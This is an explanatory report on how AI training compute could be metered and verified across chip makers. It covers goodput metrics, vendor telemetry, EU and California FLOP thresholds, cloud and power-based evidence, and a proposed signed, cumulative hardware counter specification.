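Scheduling goodput = time when a job has all its chips at once / total capacity

Runtime goodput = productive time saved in checkpoints / time when the job has all its chips

Program goodput = ideal execution time / actual execution time

The first two ratios use chip-time, the number of chips multiplied by hours. If a job crashes, the work since its last checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, doesn't count, because the job has to repeat it. The ideal execution time is how long the program's operations would take at the chip's peak rate.

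Suppose a fleet has 100,000 chip-hours available. Jobs have all the chips they need for 96,000 of those chip-hours, and 86,400 produce progress that is saved. The same work would have taken 43,200 chip-hours at peak rate. The three ratios are 96%, 90% and 50%, and MPG is their product, 43.2%.

Google calculates a program's ideal run time from the operations in XLA's unoptimised graph. If the compiler then fuses two operations and cuts the actual run time from 10 to 8 milliseconds, the ideal time stays the same and program goodput rises by 25%. Under a traditional roofline analysis, the same improvement could look like a loss, because the fused program may use less of the chip's arithmetic or memory capacity.

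MPG also leads to a FLOP total, although Wongpanich and colleagues don't use it for this:

FLOP = MPG × capacity in chip-seconds × peak rate

With a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the example gives about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. This would be a poor measure of compute. It leaves out work that the chips did but that was lost in a crash. It also counts operations that the compiler removed before the program ran, and it has the cost model's problems with loops and custom kernels.

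Few numbers have been published. Scheduling goodput is above 95% for jobs of every size. It is highest for the smallest and largest jobs because the scheduler is more likely to interrupt medium-sized ones. Overlapping communication with computation raised throughput by up to 1.38 times and let a 500-billion-parameter language model reach 72% FLOPS utilization on 1,024 chips. An automatic tuning system continuously adjusts about 70% of the TPU training fleet.

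Wongpanich and colleagues don't state an overall MPG for the fleet. In one comparison, they identify the workloads only as segments A, B and C, and write that they can't share further specifics. The study is good evidence that Google can measure its own fleet in detail and that duty cycle is a bad measure of useful work, but an outsider can't use it to calculate how much Google computed.

They also think the method would work on other makers' chips. Scheduling goodput could come from any cluster manager's logs, and program goodput from a compiler such as XLA or Triton. A regulator could ask several operators for the same three ratios, but each operator would calculate them with its own software.

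### Maia and MTIA

Outsiders can rent a TPU or a Trainium chip and test it. That is much harder with Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA, which the companies built mainly for their own services. Outsiders usually see only the output of models running on them and have no access to the chips or their readings.

Both companies presumably have profilers and telemetry for these chips, since their engineers have to find slow programs and broken machines. Meta's asicmon, for example, collects readings from several kinds of accelerator. But an outsider can't tell whether a Maia or MTIA chip counts operations, busy cycles or something else. Only the last of the five questions at the beginning has a clear answer, which is that the company controls the reading.

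### TPUs and Trainium in other companies' buildings

TPUs are no longer confined to Google's cloud. *Google Further Encroaches on Nvidia’s Turf With New AI Chip Push* (Efrati, Woo and Gardizy) reported that Google was pitching them to Meta and big financial institutions for use in their own data centres. The Decoder calls the programme TPU@Premises. In February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Meta had agreed to rent TPUs in Google's cloud but had not yet reached a separate deal to buy millions of them.

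By October 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, was making billions of dollars from TPU sales, according to Reuters' *Google's Nvidia chip challenge boosts cloud sales, crimps cash flow*. Alphabet expects these sales to grow significantly in 2027. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* names the AI developer Anthropic as a customer for TPUs in its own data centres. Google also sells TPUs through a cloud venture with the investment firm Blackstone.

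Amazon is at least a year behind in selling its chips. In June 2026, AWS was still only considering selling Trainium chips, after years of declining requests to buy them, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon explores selling Trainium AI chips*. By the end of November, it planned to start sales in late 2027, as TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) reports. Amazon is already testing Trainium in data centres it doesn't operate, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers Ahead of Systems Rollout* (2026).

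The reported terms do not specify who will receive the readings from these chips. Google sells TPU systems with networking, storage and software included, and Amazon also plans an integrated package, so buyers will probably depend on the makers' libraries and definitions. But a buyer who owns the building can install its own power meters, keep its own records and block connections to the maker. Google might then know less about a TPU it has sold than about one it rents out. A law that relied on cloud companies' reports would miss the sold chips unless it also covered their new owners.

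### Should cloud companies report on their customers?

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation. These companies would keep records of large-scale computing and help verify what their customers report. The proposal has practical advantages because there are far fewer large cloud companies than AI developers, and the cloud companies already know how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Regulators could start with these records without waiting for a new kind of chip.

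Customers can also check Google's reports against their own records. If Google reported that a customer had used 10,000 TPUs in March, but the customer had paid for only 5,000, the customer would have a reason to object and an invoice as evidence.

There is no such second party when Google trains its own Gemini models, because Google supplies the chips, runs the program, calculates the total and stores the evidence. Google would also be reporting on competitors such as Anthropic, which also uses TPUs. Even an honest report could contain details about a competitor's training that the competitor would rather keep from Google.

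If a developer trained half of a model on TPUs and half on Trainium, Google and Amazon would each see only half of the training. A regulator who received both reports couldn't simply average a TensorCore utilization of 40% and a NeuronCore utilization of 40%, because AWS hasn't defined the numerator and denominator of its percentage.

Cloud reports are a sensible way to find large customers worth examining more closely, but they are weak evidence about an operator's own models, which include some of the most important.

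### Billing, power, auditors and test workloads

Billing records give an upper limit on how much computation was done. Renting 10,000 chips for 30 days comes to 7.2 million chip-hours. If each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in its fastest format, together they can't have done more than 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true total may be much lower. For example, it would be about 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 15% utilization, as in the tpu-info example. Bills are hard to falsify when two companies have copies, but an operator that uses its own chips doesn't have to issue a bill.

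Electricity meters also cover chips that the operator uses internally, and the power company can read them without the operator's software. If a building has 10,000 chips that each draw 1 kilowatt when busy, a reading of 10 megawatts would contradict the operator's claim that they were idle. But a secret job on 200 chips would add at most 2% of that, which changes in cooling could easily hide. Power readings also can't distinguish training a new model from running an old one for customers.

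An auditor with access to the operator's systems could look for such a job by comparing the scheduler's logs with the chips' readings. The auditor would need the raw readings as well as the dashboard, because the collector renames metrics and the dashboard leaves some out. Choosing the chips and dates at random would also help, because the operator couldn't prepare only the records it expected to show.

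Running a known workload can show whether the readings are right. On a TPU v5e, which has a peak of 197 trillion FLOP/s, multiplying 700 pairs of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices per second should produce an average TensorCore utilization of about 49%. The pauses between multiplications should vary at random so that the tool's 10-microsecond samples don't keep landing at the same point in the cycle.

Anyone can run this test on rented TPUs and publish the result. To check the TPUs Google uses to train its own models, an auditor would have to run the test inside Google's data centres, on chips the auditor picked, with the software Google normally uses there.

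## A common unit for a compute meter

The EU and California impose duties on developers of AI models trained with more than a given number of operations. Neither requires developers to read hardware counters, so they can estimate the number, and the European Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. An outsider who wanted to check these estimates would need a unit that every maker's chips can report. Matrix operations, counted separately for each number format, are the closest to such a unit.

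### What the laws count

The EU AI Act expresses cumulative training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). Above 10²⁵ FLOP, it presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and the developer must notify the Commission. California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations".

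The word "integer" could make a large difference. The AI Act's definition, which Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition* reproduces, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". If a developer did all of a model's matrix multiplications in 8-bit integers, those operations would count in full in California but not at all under a literal reading of the EU definition. The EU definition also includes assignments, so storing a number would count as an operation, but none of the makers' counters work that way.

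Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act, developers can choose any method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A developer who reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have exceeded the threshold by using 1.17 × 10²⁵ and still be within the margin. Developers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

The guidelines describe two methods. The architecture-based one calculates the operations from the model, for example as 6 FLOP per parameter and token. The hardware-based one uses this formula:

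C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak rate of each chip and U the "average percentage of GPU utilisation". The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* state that they aren't legally binding but guide enforcement, which began on 2 August 2026.

SB 53 doesn't seem to require a meter either. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists duties such as publishing safety frameworks, assessing catastrophic risks and publishing transparency reports, but not measuring operations on the chip.

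### Operations that count and operations that don't

Even a perfect chip counter wouldn't give the legal total, because it would record everything the chip does, including work outside the legal definition of the computation that went into a model. The Commission excludes recomputation, evaluations, failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and the training of auxiliary models such as reward models (which score another model's answers).

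Suppose the counters in a data centre record 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If 4 × 10²⁴ of that was recomputation, 3 × 10²⁴ was evaluation and 2 × 10²⁴ went into failed experiments, the legal total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Some computation done elsewhere also has to be added. If a developer trains on synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, the computation used to generate it counts, including for discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. If another data centre generated them, the counters where the training took place wouldn't include this work.

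The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, has similar rules in *Measuring Training Compute*, which also leaves out recomputation and discarded versions of a model. It allows approximations that change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring the addition of biases. This simplifies metering, because a meter could leave out most of the arithmetic that a large language model does outside the matrix unit.

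### One training run, several totals

Take 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, running for 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, at an MFU of 40%. The Commission's formula gives:

10,000 × 2,500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10²⁵ FLOP

Now suppose the monitoring tool shows 90% because the chips were running some program 90% of the time. Using 90% for U gives 2.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The excess is 56% of the reported figure, nearly twice the permitted margin.

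The annex to the guidelines gives the formula but doesn't define "GPU utilisation". MFU fits best because, like the guidelines, it excludes recomputation. If the developer recomputed the whole forward pass, HFU would give 1.33 × 10²⁵, which is a third too high. The excess is 25% of the reported figure, though, so it would be within the margin.

The formula can also give too low a result. If the chips do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, a tool that divides by the 8-bit peak shows an MFU of 20% for the same run. Using that 20% with the 16-bit peak in the formula gives 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the true total. Both peaks could come from official documentation, and the result is wrong only because U and H use different ones.

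The formula can also give the wrong total for a cluster with several types of chip, for which the Commission recommends a weighted average of their peak rates. Suppose half of the 10,000 chips have a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and an MFU of 50%, while the other half have a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and an MFU of 20%. Together they do 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The average peak is 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the average MFU is 35%, so the formula gives 5.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is 17% too high. Calculating each type separately and adding the results avoids this error.

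People often don't have a measured utilization, so they assume one. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples, including one for a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI assumed 30% for the image model iGPT-L, which took 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s, and estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Assuming 50% would raise that estimate to 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

### Chip-hours times peak rate

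The simplest unit leaves out utilization, like the upper limit from billing records:

upper limit = chips × seconds × peak rate

This method works for every chip with a published peak rate, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts it for initial assessments. In the example above, it gives 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2.5 times the true total.

The result is an upper limit only if it uses the peak for the chip's fastest format, since an outsider may not know which format the developer used. If halving the number of bits doubles the speed, a chip's 4-bit peak is four times its 16-bit peak. For a run in bfloat16 at 40% MFU, the limit would then be ten times the compute actually used.

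To make this unit comparable, regulators would have to publish one list of peak rates that either includes sparse rates for every chip or excludes them for every chip. The estimate would still be rough, but it would normally be too high rather than too low. If the upper limit for a company's whole stock of chips is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the company can't have trained a model above the EU threshold on those chips in that period.

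### Matrix operations by number format

A better unit would be the number of operations the matrix unit performed, totaled separately for each number format. These totals would fit both laws, because a regulator could add up all of them for California and only the floating-point ones for the EU.

AMD's chips come closest to supplying this now, though their counters have gaps for 8-bit floating point and sparse arithmetic. The TPU's counter would need calibration and a way to separate number formats. Huawei and AWS would have to explain where their figures come from, and Intel would have to add a count for Gaudi.

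Recomputation and padding would still make the total higher than the useful work. The makers would also have to agree on how to count a multiply-add. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts it as two operations, to match the peak rates in most specifications. A common meter should also count two, so that dividing its reading by the advertised peak gives a sensible percentage.

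### Operations weighted by bit width

US export rules use a measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP) to decide which chips need a licence. It multiplies a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation:

TPP = peak rate × bit length

For Nvidia's A100, this gives a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992 in 16-bit arithmetic and 624 × 8 = 4,992 in 8-bit arithmetic. When a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts. The Federal Register rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote 3A090, the entry for these chips. The regulations, as reproduced on CustomsMobile and last checked in August 2026, require exporters to add up the TPP of all the chips in each item on a licence application.

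TPP describes what a chip could do, but the same weighting could apply to the operations it actually performs. A 16-bit operation would count as 16 units and an 8-bit one as 8. Suppose the 10,000 chips in the example switch to 8-bit arithmetic, run twice as fast and still reach 40% of their peak. They would do 2 × 10²⁵ operations in the same time, but the weighted total would stay at 1.6 × 10²⁶.

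The weighted unit is therefore a good measure of how much of a chip's capacity someone used, but it doesn't suit the EU's threshold, because the Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. The Frontier Model Forum also counts them equally, on the grounds that a model's capabilities depend mainly on the number of operations.

Only tools that identify the number format can supply this unit. AMD's counters identify most formats, but the MI350 has one counter for both 6-bit and 4-bit numbers. If all the work was in 4 bits and a meter weighted it as 6 bits, the total would be 50% too high. The adjusted figures in Neuron Explorer and XProf come close to bit weighting, but each tool produces them only while it is recording.

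Weights also go out of date. Until 2006, US export rules rated computers by their "composite theoretical performance", which accounted for short word lengths. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), this measure couldn't keep up with changes in computer architecture, and it rated systems built from cheap microprocessors as equal to specialised supercomputers. A meter that stored the unweighted count for each format would let regulators change the weights later without changing the chips.

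### Energy

Energy is the easiest of the four units to collect from outside, but converting it to operations is much harder.

Slides by Froening (2026) divide the A100's maximum power of 400 watts by its peak rate in each format:

| Arithmetic on the A100 | Peak (trillion operations/s) | Energy per operation (picojoules) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, vector units | 19.5 | 20.51 |
| 32-bit, matrix units | 156 | 2.56 |
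| 16-bit, matrix units | 312 | 1.28 |
| 8-bit integer, matrix units | 624 | 0.64 |

By these figures, 3.6 gigawatt-hours could power 10²⁵ 16-bit operations, twice as many 8-bit integer operations, or about 6 × 10²³ operations on the vector units. Real chips don't run at peak speed or always draw full power, so the true range may differ.

Energy use predicts FLOP better than one might expect when the chip and number format are known. *FLOP Around and Find Out* describes a test on two V100s that ran small language-model training programs in 16-bit floating point. The researcher measured power twice per second, fitted an estimator to two thirds of 88 program configurations, and used it to predict the FLOP of the others. PyTorch's FlopCounterMode provided the correct FLOP counts.

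The median error was 15.1% for an estimator that used power, memory activity and traffic between the two chips. It was 12.9% with power alone and 10.4% with a small neural network. These medians are well within the Commission's 30%, though half of the configurations had errors above the median.

The researcher then tried to fool the estimators by changing the programs. The median error rose to about 25% under the most effective strategy, and the worst case was an undercount of 41%. The neural network was the most accurate on unaltered programs but the easiest to fool. One person designed both the estimators and the attacks, so a team that knew less about the estimators might have had more trouble fooling them, though a better-funded team might have caused larger errors.

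The test also doesn't show that one calibration would work for chips from several makers. Based on the efficiency differences Lee and colleagues measured, applying an A100 calibration to Gaudi 2 would underestimate the work by 33% for language models and overestimate it by 39% for recommendation systems.

| Unit | Chips that could supply it now | What is missing | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
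| Chip-hours × peak | All | An agreed list of peak rates | 2.5 times too high at 40% MFU, or 10 times if the peak is for 4 bits and the run used 16 |
| Matrix operations by format | AMD for most formats, others partly or after calibration | A counter on Gaudi, definitions on the others | A third too high with full recomputation, more for badly padded matrices |
| Operations × bit width | AMD for most formats, Trainium and some TPUs in profiles | The format of every operation | As above, plus up to 50% where 6-bit and 4-bit work share a counter |
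| Energy | All, with an external meter | Calibration for each chip, format and type of program | A median of 10–15% in one test on honest programs, far more if the format is unknown |

### Proposals that don't rely on counters

Some proposals for verifying training runs avoid comparing counters. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system with three parts. Firmware on the chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the neural network's weights, the numbers it learns. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how the run produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the supply of chips, so that nobody could secretly collect a large number of them.

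This outline doesn't require a FLOP counter, because an inspector who can match a snapshot to a documented training run can calculate the operations from the documents, in the same way on every chip. However, every chipmaker would have to add the snapshot function to its firmware, and inspectors would have to be able to find the weights in each chip's memory. The developer would also have to reveal enough to prove the claim without disclosing the model, which Shavit treats as a separate technical problem.

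The power-based estimator also works without operation counters, but it needs calibration for each chip. Heim, Fist and colleagues propose using cloud companies' records, which would give chip-hours.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, as part of the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. In the abstract, they call for standardised methods and distinguish between verifying declared training runs and finding undeclared ones. This distinction affects how accurate a meter has to be.

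### How exact does a meter have to be?

A rough estimate of training compute is arguably enough. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes thresholds as a way to identify models that may be high-risk and trigger further scrutiny. If that is all a threshold does, an error of 30% matters only for models near it. A model estimated to have used 10²⁶ FLOP would be above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ even if the estimate were five times too high. The threshold is also a round number, so a very exact count would add little.

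That argument is convincing when a developer reports honestly about a known model, but less so for an agreement between rival countries. *FLOP Around and Find Out* argues that the parties to such an agreement can't assume that everyone complies. Verifiers would then need a measurement independent of the developer.

The error also matters more when verifiers are looking for hidden work. A company that runs 100,000 of the chips in the example for a year at 40% MFU does about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With a 10% meter error, it could leave 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP out of its account without anyone noticing. That is enough to train a model above California's threshold, and even a 1% error would be enough for one above the EU's.

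But for most purposes, a count with a 10% error that nobody can tamper with would be better than an exact count that passes through the operator's own software, where the operator could change it. A treaty would ideally have both, plus other evidence. *FLOP Around and Find Out* also warns against relying on FLOP estimates alone, because a single failure could then defeat the whole system.

### A minimal specification

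Makers wouldn't have to build the same counter to produce comparable readings. They would have to agree on five things.

The meter should count each multiplication or addition by the matrix unit, with a separate total for each input format. It should include operations on padding, because the hardware performs them and can't always distinguish padding from other zeros. Each chipmaker would publish its block sizes so that others can estimate the padding. For sparse arithmetic, the simplest rule is to count only the multiplications the chip carries out and keep a separate total for those it skips.

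The makers would also need reference workloads, to show that the counters follow these definitions. Epoch AI shows why this is necessary. It ran the same networks with different numbers of examples at a time and found that one profiler's count per example changed in some of them, although it should have stayed the same. A short list of tests would catch this and most of the other problems described so far:

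| Test | Expected reading |
|---|---|
| The 4,096-wide multiplication in each format | 137,438,953,472 operations in that format's total |
| The same multiplication with 2:4 sparsity | Half of that in the normal total and half in the total for skipped operations |
| A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix times a 4,096 × 100 matrix | 3.36 billion operations plus the padding implied by the published block size |
| A small model with different numbers of examples at a time | The same count per example, apart from padding |
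| A training step with and without full recomputation | A ratio of about 4 to 3 |
| A steady series of multiplications while a profiler starts and stops | No missing operations |

Every reading should come with an error bound. When a multiplication fits the blocks exactly, the count should have no error. For whole models, a bound of 1% would be much stricter than the Commission's margin and still leave room for rounding. A maker that rotates its counters between formats would have to give a larger bound or add registers.

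The registers also have to be cumulative, and no driver, profiler or restart should be able to clear them. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a 64-bit register that counted every operation would overflow after about five hours. If it counted in AMD's unit of 512 operations, it would overflow after 109 days. A meter read once a year should therefore use a larger unit or a wider register.

The last requirement is a digital signature, which would let an auditor detect whether a reading was changed after it left the chip. The auditor would send the chip a random number, and the chip would return it with its serial number and totals, all signed with a secret key stored in the hardware. Because the random number is different each time, the operator couldn't pass off an old reading as a new one. The readings described in the earlier sections have no such signature.

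A signature proves only that the reading came from a chip with the right key. If the maker also owns the chip, the maker could in principle create a key for a chip that doesn't exist or design a counter that doesn't count everything. So auditors would still have to run the reference workloads on chips they choose themselves.
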